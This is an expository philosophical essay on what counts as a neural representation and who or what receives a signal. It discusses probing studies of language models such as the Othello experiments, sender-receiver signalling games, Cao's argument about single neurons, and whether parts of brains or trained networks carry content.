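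The exclusive-or pair also shows that information can be present in a form that is hard to use. A later unit that only weighs and adds the two activations can't determine whether the light is on, for the same reason that no weights could separate wild animals from tame ones after we exchanged the elephant and the cow. A third cell, C, that is active when exactly one of A and B is active would carry no more information than the pair, but a later unit could read it with a single threshold.

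*Conditional probing* (2021) uses a measure of information relative to a chosen family of probes. If we allow only *linear* probes, which weigh and add activations, A and B together carry zero usable bits about the light and C carries one. Usable information can therefore increase as a system processes its input, and a coarse state can carry more of it than a fine one. Which state carries more depends on the family of probes, and since the mathematics doesn't determine that choice, we have to look at what the system itself does with its states.

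### What a probe finds and what the system uses

A probe's success shows only that the experimenter can extract the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. Its brain may carry easily decoded information about the texture of the walls that makes no difference to the search. Conversely, the signals leaving the eye contain information that animals need about which objects are in view, but the brain must process the signals further before it can use that information. A powerful probe might do that processing itself and find objects in a state from which the rest of the system could never recover them. Such problems were already familiar by 2021, when *Does My Representation Capture X?* warned that probing could lead to premature or incorrect claims.

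We know every connection in an artificial network, but as Harding points out, knowing exactly how the later layers transform a list of numbers tells us very little about how they treat nouns. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and suggests making them realistic by requiring each probe to be linear and no larger than it needs to be for its level of success. Harding admits that both restrictions may be wrong for a given network. This is why an ablation must reduce the information available to every plausible probe. If it does so for only one, the network may still be extracting the information in another way. Nobody can train every probe, so in practice researchers would train several and treat them as a sample.

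Interventions can mislead too. The activations that carry information about singular and plural may also carry the grammatical structure of the sentence. If an experimenter removes the information about number and accidentally scrambles the structure, the output will get worse for the wrong reason. Yanai Elazar and colleagues guarded against this by comparing their intervention with a random one of the same size. Sometimes two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, and Harding suggests that it may then be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent. Researchers can also copy a state from one run of a network into another. This method belongs with the theory of causal abstraction, which is the basis for the account of computation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (Geiger, Harding and Icard 2025).

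Neuroscientists have less control over what their interventions change. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, complains that they often define vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes, or electrical or chemical processes. An intervention on a brain usually changes several of these at once, so even a clear effect on memory may not show whether the vehicle was a population of cells, the synapses between them or the molecules inside them.

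### A network that played Othello

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Their experiment became a standard example in discussions of whether such models represent anything. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a board. The model still learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise.

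In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Li's team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations alone. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, which Goldstein and Levinstein take as strong evidence that the activations carry information about the board.

The network's activations carry information about the board, but so does the input. The list of moves determines the board completely, so by the data-processing inequality no layer can carry more information about the board than the list does. The network might, however, have put the information into a more usable form. The probes with the 1.7% error were nonlinear, and linear probes did much worse, so the nonlinear probes may have been computing part of the board themselves. But probes of the same kind did much worse on an untrained network, which is evidence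 against this.

Li's team then altered the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a single disc's colour changed, and let the network continue. The moves it proposed now fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This is evidence that the network uses the information and that error is possible, because it proposed moves that were illegal in the actual game but that one would expect if it had the board wrong in that way.

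In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well when they classify a disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. The exclusive-or relation helps to explain why. Let t = 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let m = 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc is then black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can read m but can't multiply it by t, so it fails on colour. Tracking ownership simplifies the network's task, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's moves by shifting its activations along the directions their probes had found.

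So the first probes had detected real information, but the description of it was slightly wrong. "Black" and "mine" carry the same information once we know whose turn it is, so researchers had to ask about the format of the information to tell which one the network was using.

The content here concerns the state of a game, and Harding's conditions are likewise relative to a task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks a general account of representation should avoid such relativity, though it does little harm when the aim is to test one network on one task.

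### Wrong or broken

Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. A layer that carries no information about nouns and verbs can't misrepresent the part of speech of "waltzes". But carrying information isn't enough to explain error, as Baker and colleagues show with the case of a person wearing prism glasses that swap left and right. At first the person reaches to the left for things on the right, because their brain misrepresents where things are. Yet their visual system is undamaged and carries as much information about location as anyone else's, since swapping left and right loses none.

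*What Are Neural Representations?* (Hacohen, 2022) describes a common view that to represent something is to have the function of tracking it. On this view, a representation can fail because a part is damaged or because the surroundings are misleading. Harding allows that failure of the second kind can be misrepresentation, but notes that some theorists, such as Karen Neander's followers, would usually deny it. If they are right, misrepresentation is more like malfunction than the example of the prism glasses suggests.

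A part of a system can be wrong only if its state is supposed to match some condition in the world. Most transistors in a processor have no such condition to match, so when one sticks, it is broken but not wrong about anything. Being small and electronic doesn't prevent a part from being wrong, though. Suppose a memory cell in a car's computer should be on when a door is open. If ice jams the door sensor, the cell stays off while the door is open, and the car gives no warning. The cell is then in the wrong state, even though every transistor in it works perfectly.

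A neuron can be broken, wrong, or both. Suppose a cell fires when there is food on the left, and its firing makes the animal turn left. If the cell dies, it is broken and represents nothing. If the cell is healthy but a mirror makes it fire when the food is on the right, it is wrong about where the food is. If damage makes the cell fire in an empty room, and the animal turns left, the cell is both broken and wrong.

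Suppose the animal turns according to the average activity of a hundred such cells, and one of them fires when it shouldn't. Correcting that cell would make almost no difference to where the animal goes, so by Harding's test it misrepresents nothing, and we might prefer to call its firing noise. But removing any one of the other cells would make almost no difference either. If we tested the cells one by one, we would conclude that none of them is used, although together they guide the animal. We also couldn't conclude that each cell lacks content, just as every copy of a newspaper contains the news even though burning one copy hardly affects what the public knows.

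The exclusive-or pair is the clearest case for representational content in a population. Suppose the light is on but both cells are active, so that whatever reads the pair responds as if the light were off. Switching off either cell would correct the mistake. There is no basis for saying which cell is wrong, so it seems best to say that the pair is wrong. This agrees with the result that each cell alone carries zero bits about the light.

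Not everyone thinks the third condition is necessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, since its standards for beliefs already include accuracy. Yetman drops it because neither correct nor incorrect representation explains anything by itself. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation enable *robust* behaviour, which survives small changes in the conditions, whether or not it succeeds. The example shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee success. But a map can also have a street in the wrong place, and without some notion of error we couldn't distinguish an inaccurate map from an accurate one used badly.

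Scientists may be reluctant to speak of error. Favela and Machery recall in their *Reply to Ben Baker* that the neuroscientists and psychologists they surveyed were "unwilling to assign misrepresentation" to brain activity. Baker had suggested that these scientists prefer causal descriptions partly because they do not think or care about content in the brain. If he is right, their use of the word "represents" is poor evidence that the third condition holds.

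### Kinds of evidence in neuroscience

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence that neuroscientists give for representations into four kinds. Their example is a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while researchers record some neural response r. To find out whether r represents ripeness, s, they would ask four things:

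- Sensitivity: how much of the uncertainty about ripeness does r remove? The measure is I(s; r) / H(s).
- Specificity: how much of the variation in r comes with changes in ripeness, rather than with something else?
- Invariance: does r stay the same when other features change, such as the colour of the packaging?
- Functionality: does the brain use r downstream, for example in deciding whether to eat the apple?

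The answers depend on which other features the researchers consider. If all the ripe apples are red, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend using a variety that can stay green when ripe, to distinguish the two responses. A response may also have no function because it is only activity that has spread from a neighbouring area.

A coarser description can never have higher sensitivity than a finer one, because of the data-processing inequality, but it can have higher specificity. Suppose half the apples are ripe, and a neuron fires three spikes for a ripe apple and none for an unripe one. The three spikes fall at random in ten time slots, giving 120 equally likely patterns. Both the exact pattern and the number of spikes carry one bit about ripeness, so both have the maximum sensitivity of 1. But the exact pattern has an entropy of 1 + ½ log₂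 120, or about 4.45 bits, while the number of spikes has an entropy of 1 bit. Specificity, measured as I(s; r) / H(r), is therefore about 0.22 for the pattern and 1 for the number.

This is only a weak reason to prefer the firing rate. We could get a perfect score more easily by counting every brain state that occurs with a ripe apple, however varied, as one state. Grouping by number of spikes is better only if the cells that receive the spikes respond in the same way to all 120 patterns. So we can use specificity to propose a grain, but we need functionality to confirm it.

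Baker and colleagues instead distinguish three levels of representation, each suited to some kinds of research. At Level 1, anything that carries information is a representation, so even a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the agent's goals or in a format that the agent could use, which researchers often test with linear probes. At Level 3, the system must actually use the information.

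| | Harding | Pohl and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Information | Sensitivity | Level 1 |
| Varies with little else | No separate condition | Specificity and invariance | No separate level |
| Has a usable format | Restrictions on probes | No separate dimension | Level 2 |
| Affects what the system does | Use | Functionality | Level 3 |

Baker and colleagues insist that the higher levels are no more correct than the lower ones. But the claim that content is absent at fine grains makes sense only at Level 2 or 3, because at Level 1 the ions represent whatever the spikes do. Level 1 also allows too many contents. A cell in V1 would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture at once.

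### Representations and causal mediators

John Krakauer and William Ramsey think this kind of evidence is too weak. They criticise an earlier version of the framework, set out in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024). As Sprevak and Fallon summarise the objection, we can explain and predict just as much by calling the neural response a *causal mediator*, something that passes on the effect of one thing to another. The ripe apple makes a cell fire, and the firing makes the person eat, so if we silence the cell, ripeness will no longer affect what the person eats. Adding that the cell *represents* ripeness doesn't seem to predict anything more.

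The tension in a bicycle's brake cable carries information about how hard the rider squeezes the lever, and the brake uses it to slow the wheel. If the cable has stretched, a hard squeeze produces too little tension, and if we correct the tension, the bicycle brakes better. Read literally, Harding's three conditions imply that the stretched cable misrepresents the squeeze. Most people would say that it needs adjusting. Yetman quotes a similar complaint from Ramsey about artificial networks, where researchers call almost any causal intermediary between input and output a representation. Harding could answer that the conditions are meant for complex linguistic tasks, which Harding believes can't be clearly explained without representations, whereas tension explains everything about the cable. But then whether something counts as a representation depends largely on the complexity of the task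 and not on the three conditions.

Krakauer and Ramsey would set a higher standard by asking, among other things, how higher-level computations *consume* the state. In effect, they would require a competent receiver, and the brake pads are presumably not one.

Defenders of representation have several replies, one of which appeals to robustness. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. The physical causes differ for each route, but if the squirrel represents where the feeder is, a single explanation covers every route. This reply works best for flexible behaviour, where it gives us a reason to prefer a coarse-grained explanation. It gives us little reason to attribute representation to the cell that responds to ripe apples, which may do only one thing.

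Another reply is that causal mediation doesn't tell us which cause to mention. A neuron in V1 responds to an edge only because cells in the eye and at several stages in between respond first, and it mediates between all of these and behaviour. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that neuroscientists justify focusing on the edge and neglecting the nearer causes by saying that the neuron represents the edge. This explains why the word "represents" is useful to them, but someone with Egan's pragmatic view of content could accept this argument without thinking that the neuron has content in any stronger sense. Richmond similarly argues that representational notions help scientists build and understand models of the brain's causal structure, though he defends a realist account of such explanations.

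The reply that best explains error appeals to history. *Commentary on Favela and Machery* argues that causal descriptions are incomplete, and that evolution, development and learning matter to what a brain's activity is about. If a cell's connections survived because its firing helped the animal find ripe fruit, we can say what the firing was supposed to match, and so when it is wrong. Describing only what a causal mediator does now provides no such standard. But a history of selection can also give a brake cable or a heart valve a function, so this reply still needs the other conditions.

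In *The Evidence for Representations*, Kenneth Aizawa questions an assumption that both sides seem to share, that evidence for representations must come from what neural responses correlate with. Aizawa's alternative is *abduction*, inferring something unobserved because it would explain what we do observe. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley reasoned this way in the work on nerve cells that won them a Nobel Prize. In 1948 Edward Tolman inferred from how rats find their way through mazes that they have "cognitive maps", long before anyone had recorded a cell that might belong to one. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the hippocampus that they took to represent the rat's position and orientation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a similar attitude to trained networks. They compare learned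 features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them.

Abduction gives a reason to believe in representations that doesn't depend on measuring information, so the data-processing inequality is no obstacle to it. But a rat's behaviour in a maze might support the existence of a map without showing whether the map's vehicle is a cell, a population or something else. We need recordings to find that out, and Aizawa concedes that nobody has yet worked out how the two kinds of evidence fit together.

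## Who receives the signal: a neuron, a population or the whole organism

One way to look for the vehicle of a rat's map of a maze is to ask what responds to each candidate vehicle, and who does better or worse as a result. On *sender-receiver* accounts of content, a state is a signal about the world only if something uses it to act and the action's success depends on how the world is. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed an influential account of this kind in 1984. Brian Skyrms later used mathematical models of evolution to study how signals arise.

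### A game with two states

In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga describes the simplest of Skyrms's models. The world is in one of two equally likely states, S₁ or S₂. A sender sees the state but can respond only by producing one of two signals, M₁ or M₂. A receiver sees only the signal and responds with one of two acts, A₁ or A₂. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state (A₁ in S₁, or A₂ in S₂) and 0 otherwise.

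The sender has four possible strategies, because it can use either signal in each state. The receiver also has four, which makes 16 pairs of strategies:

| How the pair behaves | Number of pairs | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The signal varies with the state, and the act always fits | 2 | 1 |
| The signal varies with the state, and the act never fits | 2 | 0 |
| The sender always sends the same signal, or the receiver always does the same thing, or both | 12 | ½ |

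David Lewis, whose 1969 book on convention inspired both Millikan's work and Skyrms's, called the two perfect pairs *signalling systems*. M₁ goes with S₁ in one system and M₂ goes with S₁ in the other, so nothing about M₁ itself makes it a signal of S₁.

The players don't need to understand the game. In the evolutionary version, individuals meet at random, play both roles and leave more offspring if their payoffs are higher. If xᵢ is the share of the population with strategy i, fᵢ is the average payoff of that strategy and φ is the average payoff of the whole population, then xᵢ changes at the rate xᵢ(fᵢ − φ). Suppose 60% of the population use one signalling system and 40% use the other. An individual scores 1 when it meets a user of the same system and 0 otherwise, so the two averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and φ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The majority's share grows at the rate 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.52)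 = 0.048, and eventually the whole population uses the majority's system. Almost every population that starts with a mixture of all the strategies also ends up with a signalling system.

We can also calculate how much information a signal carries. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, give a formula that amounts to log₂[P(S | M) / P(S)] for a signal M and a state S. In a signalling system, M₁ raises the probability of S₁ from ½ to 1, so it carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit about S₁. If the sender makes a mistake 10% of the time, M₁ carries log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits about S₁ and log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits about S₂. The second value is negative because M₁ makes S₂ less likely. The average, weighted by how often each state occurs with M₁, is about 0.53 bits.

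Skyrms identifies the signal's content with the list of these numbers, one for each state. This makes content easy to measure, but gives the receiver little role in determining it. If the receiver ignores the signal and always performs A₁, the numbers stay the same, although the average payoff falls to ½. The account also makes it hard to see how a signal could be false. When the sender mistakenly produces M₁ in S₂, the signal makes S₂ less likely without ruling it out, so its content is still compatible with S₂ being the actual state.

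Millikan's approach is *teleological*, meaning that content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use a representation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). A function here is an effect that explains why a trait survived. For example, one function of the pancreas is to produce insulin, because that effect explains why animals have a pancreas. On Artiga's version of the approach, a state is a representation if it passes between a sender whose function is to produce it in a certain condition and a receiver whose function is to respond to it in a certain way. Its content is the condition that explains why that response worked in the past.

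Meerkats have different alarm calls for mammals, snakes and birds of prey. If responding to the snake call helped earlier meerkats because there were snakes nearby, the call is about snakes, and a meerkat that makes it on seeing a stick has raised a false alarm. Skyrms thinks an adequate account of a signal's informational content doesn't need functions. Artiga replies that selection in Skyrms's own models gives senders and receivers functions, so Millikan's account, which relies on functions, is another way to interpret the same models without adding anything to them.

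### Cao's argument about neurons

These accounts don't require senders and receivers to be whole animals. When a small dark object moves past a frog, the frog's visual system can be the sender and the system that controls its tongue can be the receiver. Single neurons also seem to be natural candidates, since each gets input from some cells and affects others. But Rosa Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience, argued in 2012 that a single neuron is at best a very weak receiver of signals about the outside world.

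Cao requires a receiver to be *competent*, meaning that it can gain rewards from its environment by acting on the signals it gets, and *flexible*, meaning that the signal doesn't completely fix its response. The flexibility condition is presumably meant to separate signals from mere triggers. A falling domino always knocks over the next one, and we can explain this without supposing that the first domino signals anything to the second.

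Neurons do get rewards in some sense, and Artiga reports that Cao distinguishes three kinds:

- A neuron may benefit directly, as when support cells called astrocytes supply it with more fuel after a burst of activity.
- It may belong to a group of neurons that does its task well, which helps all the members to survive.
- It may help the whole animal to reproduce, so that there are more neurons of its type in the next generation.

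The first kind of reward depends on conditions close to the neuron, which don't include snakes or fruit. Cao writes that the world in which a neuron can act "consists entirely of more neurons and the supporting cells around them". If a neuron is a competent receiver in that world, the signals it gets are about other cells. The other two kinds of reward may well depend on snakes and fruit, but a neuron can't obtain them by its own response, because what the animal does usually depends on many neurons.

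Single neurons also have little flexibility. A neuron either fires or doesn't, depending on whether it gets enough excitation within a short time. Learning can change its response to the same input, since connections often strengthen when the cells on both sides are active together. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* emphasises that connections between neurons set the criteria for firing, so the effect of a spike depends on the cell that receives it. A neuron is therefore less like a domino, but it still has only a few possible responses.

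Cao's argument gives populations little advantage over single neurons. Most patterns of activity in a mammal's sensory areas can't move a muscle by themselves, so a population there, like a single neuron, can affect the world only through the populations that come after it. Cao calls such groups "merely actors on the brain or representers of other brain regions". A group becomes fully competent only when it connects the senses to outward action, which Cao thinks requires the whole organism in humans.

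Artiga thinks the conditions are too strict, and points out that other sender-receiver theorists, such as Millikan, don't require receivers to be agents. It also isn't a problem that a neuron depends on many other cells for its reward. A gallbladder helps an animal only if the liver and intestine work, but storing bile is still its function.

The meerkat that responds to the call is also the animal that escapes the snake. In a brain, a cell can respond to a signal from other cells in a way that benefits the animal but hardly affects the cell itself. Cao gives a good reason to mention the animal when we explain why a response counts as a success. But her argument doesn't show that only a whole animal can respond to a signal, and it has even less bearing on how big the signal has to be.

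### Finding the senders and receivers

Artiga quotes a related problem from Peter Godfrey-Smith. We can describe any neuron's firing as a signal, as the response to an earlier signal or as the sending of a later one, depending on how we divide up the network. Artiga answers that neuroscientists have ways of choosing between such descriptions. For example, the occipital and fusiform face areas of the human brain are involved in recognising faces. One hypothesis is that the occipital area detects a face and sends its output to the fusiform area, which identifies whose face it is. Another is that the fusiform area first makes a rough classification and the occipital area then adds detail. Some people with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which counts against the first hypothesis.

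Researchers can also draw the boundaries of a receiver in the wrong place. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues trained people to recognise invented objects called "greebles", and found that part of the right fusiform gyrus no longer responded significantly more to faces. Defenders of a specialised face area replied that the researchers had included a neighbouring area that responds to bodies. Researchers can use disputes like this to work out which area responds to which stimuli, but not whether an area that responds is competent in Cao's sense.

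Cao's *Signaling in the Brain* (2014) is about what the brain's functional units are. If the brain's function is to process signals, its units are whatever sends and receives them. Neurons have been the usual choice, with spikes as the signals, but Cao suggests that synapses, the junctions between neurons, fit this description better. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses, so its firing is a response to many signals at once, whereas a single synapse has one cell on each side. Cao also considers astrocytes, which have signal-like activity of their own, and asks whether signalling will still be the best model if neurons turn out not to be the basic units.

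Some philosophers, often called holists, doubt that we can divide the brain into functional units at all, because what each part does depends on its context and on the rest of the network. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, argues that this context-dependence rules out only one, "atomist" way of dividing up a system. If he is right, the same cells could belong to different receivers in different tasks. We would then have to identify the receiver separately for each signal rather than rely on one list of units for the whole brain.

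### An escape cell, a worm and a chain of populations

Most bony fish have a pair of very large neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the hindbrain. A sudden sound or jolt on the left can make the left cell fire a single spike. The spike makes muscles on the right contract, and the fish bends away and escapes. This one cell does nearly everything Cao thinks a single neuron in a human brain can't do. Its spike moves the whole animal, and the movement's success depends on whether there is a predator on the left. If a child taps on the glass and the cell fires, we can reasonably say that the cell has misrepresented the tap as a threat.

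Dragonflies have a less extreme version of this arrangement. Target-selective descending neurons, the example in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, fire only when something with an apparent size of about one or two degrees moves in the right direction through the right part of the visual field. Their activity makes the dragonfly turn quickly onto a certain path.

Both cases suggest that whether a neuron carries content about the outside world depends on how it is connected to the senses and the muscles, not on whether it is a single cell. But the two conditions now conflict, because the muscles' response to the Mauthner cell is hardly flexible. The fish's spike is only a trigger if flexibility is required, and otherwise it is one of the clearest signals in any nervous system. Cao could allow that the spike has content but deny that the cell is its own receiver, because escaping is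 something the whole fish does.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons in its usual, hermaphrodite form. The chemical diacetyl normally attracts the worm by activating a receptor in a pair of neurons named AWA. When Emily Troemel and colleagues engineered worms in 1997 to make this receptor only in another pair, AWB, which normally detects repellent chemicals, the worms avoided diacetyl.

The same chemical had opposite effects depending on which cells it activated. If the connections from AWB survived because they led earlier worms away from harmful things, AWB's activity is about something harmful, and the engineered worms misrepresent diacetyl as harmful. This content belongs to one pair of cells, although we can't explain it without mentioning what is good or bad for the worm. Most of a mammal's neurons are much further from its muscles, so we can't assume they have contents of their own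 just because AWB does.

In a large brain, one population usually responds to another. Artiga models this as a chain. A sender detects the state of the world and produces signal B in S₁ or C in S₂. An intermediary, which receives only the sender's signal, responds to B with D and to C with F. The receiver gets only D or F, and performs A₁ or A₂. The payoffs of all three depend on whether the final act fits the state. Chains like this can evolve into signalling systems too, and then D carries a full bit about a state of the world that the intermediary never detects directly. Signals from the skin similarly pass through two intermediate stages, in the brainstem and the thalamus, before they reach the cortex. Artiga concludes that a state can represent the world even if it is isolated from it.

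Measures of information can't rule out that D is only about the sender's signal, B. If the sender makes a mistake 10% of the time and the intermediary never does, D carries 1 bit about B but only 0.85 bits about S₁. Sebastián and Artiga argue that purely informational theories therefore can't distinguish representing an object from representing an earlier state in the brain.

We can use the payoffs in Artiga's chain to tell whether D is about B or about S₁. Suppose the world is in S₂ and the sender mistakenly produces B. The intermediary correctly passes this on as D, the receiver performs A₁, and nobody gets a payoff. If D was about S₁, it was false, which explains the failure, whereas if it was about B, it was correct and the failure is unexplained. This is a good reason to think that a population deep inside the brain can be about the outside world. But it depends on the payoff at the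 end of the chain, which in an animal is usually a benefit to the whole animal.

A population can also send signals to a single cell. Another of Skyrms's games has four states and two senders. One sender can tell only whether the state is among the first two, and the other only whether it is odd or even. Each signal carries 1 bit, and the receiver needs both to identify the state. Artiga compares this to brainstem cells that get input from both ears and respond most strongly to a certain delay between the two inputs. The delay depends on the sound's direction, so the signal from one ear is not enough to identify that direction.

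Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, also gives individual neurons a role as receivers. A neon sign may in one sense represent a drink, but it functions as a representation only if it provides an input to a consumer in the street. If a pattern in the brain likewise has to be received somewhere, one candidate receiver is a single neuron on which many signals converge. Dmitri Chklovskii goes further by proposing that neurons control how their outputs affect the rest of the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Neural coding*. This could make a neuron competent, but mostly in a world of other neurons, as Cao says.

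The vehicle, the thing that responds to it and the thing that benefits can each be at a different level. For example, a pattern of activity across many cells may carry the content, a single cell may respond to that pattern, and the whole animal may benefit.

### Bits per second and what they presuppose

Neuroscientists often measure how much information a single neuron's spikes carry, and they have long described nerves in similar terms. Garson (2003) quotes Edgar Adrian, a pioneer in recording from nerve fibres, who wrote in 1928 about the information that a sense organ can transmit to the brain. Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, thinks it is too simple to combine these measurements with Cao's argument by saying that single neurons carry information only in the engineers' sense and that meaning appears only at a coarser grain.

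He accepts much of the argument against meaning in single neurons. A bacterium can be a receiver because it has evolutionary interests. Some bacteria release a signalling molecule when enough of their own kind are nearby, and others respond by joining them in a film that may keep the colony close to food. Most neurons don't divide, so they don't form lineages on which natural selection could act, and they have interests only in a very thin sense, if at all. Most single spike trains also don't reliably cause behaviour we could interpret as serving the animal's goals.

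Rathkopf's reply concerns the measurements. In one review, an auditory neuron in the frog transmits 133 bits per second with a coding efficiency of 90%, and a sensory neuron in the cricket transmits 294 bits per second with an efficiency of 50%. Coding efficiency is the share of the possible variation in the spikes that carries information about the stimulus, so the frog's neuron could carry at most about 148 bits per second and the cricket's about 588.

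Rathkopf argues that these numbers measure how well a neuron performs its function, not just how well its spikes correlate with something. To measure a neuron's capacity correctly, researchers have to present the kind of stimulus it evolved to respond to. They typically assume that this is the stimulus about which its spikes carry the most information, though some think evolution favours information per unit of energy.

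The number of bits in a signal also depends on who receives it. Rathkopf describes a photograph of a puppy with a coded message hidden in the file. The file may contain two megabits for the modem that downloads it, but one bit for someone who only needs to know whether to attack or wait. So when someone says that a neuron transmits a certain amount of information, Rathkopf takes this to mean, in part, that the neuron belongs to a system that processes meaning, and that the system's abilities depend on how well it can exploit variation in its parts.

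This is a claim about measurements of biological capacity. We can calculate the mutual information between two coins without supposing that either carries meaning, and Rathkopf allows that information theory has many uses of this kind. He also denies that a spike train must have some particular content that it evolved to convey. He holds that spikes "guide actions or inferences", a phrase he takes from Godfrey-Smith, but that the content may be visible only at a coarser grain. His reply is therefore compatible with most of Cao's conclusion.

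### What is the receiver in a trained network?

When a language model answers a question, each layer responds to the activations of the layers before it, so a later layer is an obvious candidate for the receiver. But that layer gains nothing from responding well. The whole model is another candidate because it produces the answer, but in ordinary use a right answer doesn't usually change the model's weights or help it survive. If a receiver must gain rewards by using its signals, as Cao requires, neither the layer nor the whole model seems to qualify.

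During training, success does affect how units respond to signals. Suppose a unit with activation a is connected by a weight w to a later unit. Standard training changes w by −η × δ × a, where δ measures how the model's error changes with the later unit's input and η sets the step size. The change depends on the earlier unit's signal and on how the later unit's response to it affected the error. Responses that reduce the error tend to persist, much as successful strategies spread in Skyrms's games.

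It makes more sense to think of training as the history that gives the later layers their function than as the receiver. Training ends, but the later layers continue to respond in the way they learned.

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a view of this kind in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think a model's state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information helped the system persist or reproduce. Text can supply the information because people who perceive and act in the world wrote it. This link to the world is indirect, as is most people's link to quarks and ancient cities.

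The second condition is harder to meet. A model trained only to predict text is scored on how well it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that 60% of the relevant sentences in its training data give Canberra as the capital of Australia and 40% give Sydney. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability q, its average error is −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. If we then train the model with a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, its best strategy is always to answer "Canberra".

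This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, the further training that makes chatbots helpful, harmless and accurate. Fine-tuning preserves states that help a model give true answers because those states carry information about the world. More tentatively, they think text prediction alone may be enough in some narrow domains. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if its states track the board, as in the experiments on Othello.

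One difficulty is that people often judge the model's answers. If the judges think that Australia's capital is Sydney, fine-tuning will reward "Sydney". Where the truth and the judges' opinions always agree, we can't tell from the rewards alone which of the two the model's states are about. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, raises another difficulty, which is that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a steady temperature, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. These controllers pose the same problem as the brake cable.

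If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, giving a model a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for its states to be about the world. If a language model translates commands for a separate robot controller, its states don't come to be about the world merely because the robot moves. In some newer models, however, training links images, bodily states and movements to success in a task, and may select internal states because they help the model act. Many systems also combine language models with memory, search and other tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether content in such systems belongs to the model, to a planning module or to the whole system, and suggest that different components might acquire content in different ways.

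Like Shea, they hold that content doesn't require a mind, so part of a network could be about Canberra even if the network as a whole had no beliefs.

### Which words apply only to the whole creature

Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, call it the *mereological fallacy* (from the theory of parts and wholes) to ascribe to a part of the brain what belongs to the whole creature. Rathkopf summarises their argument in four steps:

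1. Words for what agents do apply only to persons.
2. To say that something processes information is to use such words.
3. Neurons are not persons.
4. Therefore we can't describe neurons as processing information.

The argument is valid, but its first two premises are open to doubt. Rathkopf says that most philosophers of mind now reject the first. The second is doubtful because many people who say that a computer processes information don't mean that it is an agent. People also use "represents" without implying agency, as when they describe what the water tanks of Moniac represent.

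Daniel Dennett rejects the first premise, but he doesn't think psychological words are useful for every part of the brain. Rathkopf reports that Dennett considered them somewhat useful for a region like the fusiform face area but not, given what scientists knew in 2017, for the detailed activity of individual neurons. In practice, he therefore agreed with Cao about single neurons, though his reason was about what we can usefully explain and predict.

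Carrie Figdor goes further in *Pieces of Mind* (2018), arguing that when scientists apply psychological words to flies, plants or neurons, they often mean them literally. Her argument relies on mathematical models, such as a model of decision making in which evidence accumulates with some random variation until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. This model fits both people and fruit flies, which Figdor takes as evidence that both literally decide. She thinks that if a model of this sort also fits a neuron, we should be prepared to say that the neuron literally decides too.

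Bennett and Hacker could answer that sharing an equation is weak evidence that two things are of the same kind. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit, but no part of the circuit is literally stretched. Figdor's argument is stronger where the model captures what we cared about in using the word, such as weighing evidence before acting. Even then, a neuron that decided something might not be deciding about the same thing as the animal.

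### Looking for a mind by inspecting the parts

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that chatbots have beliefs, desires and understanding. They start from the whole system's behaviour, such as answering questions and giving reasons, and don't think inspecting its parts can settle whether it has these mental states. In their view, finding a representation inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to have a particular mental state.

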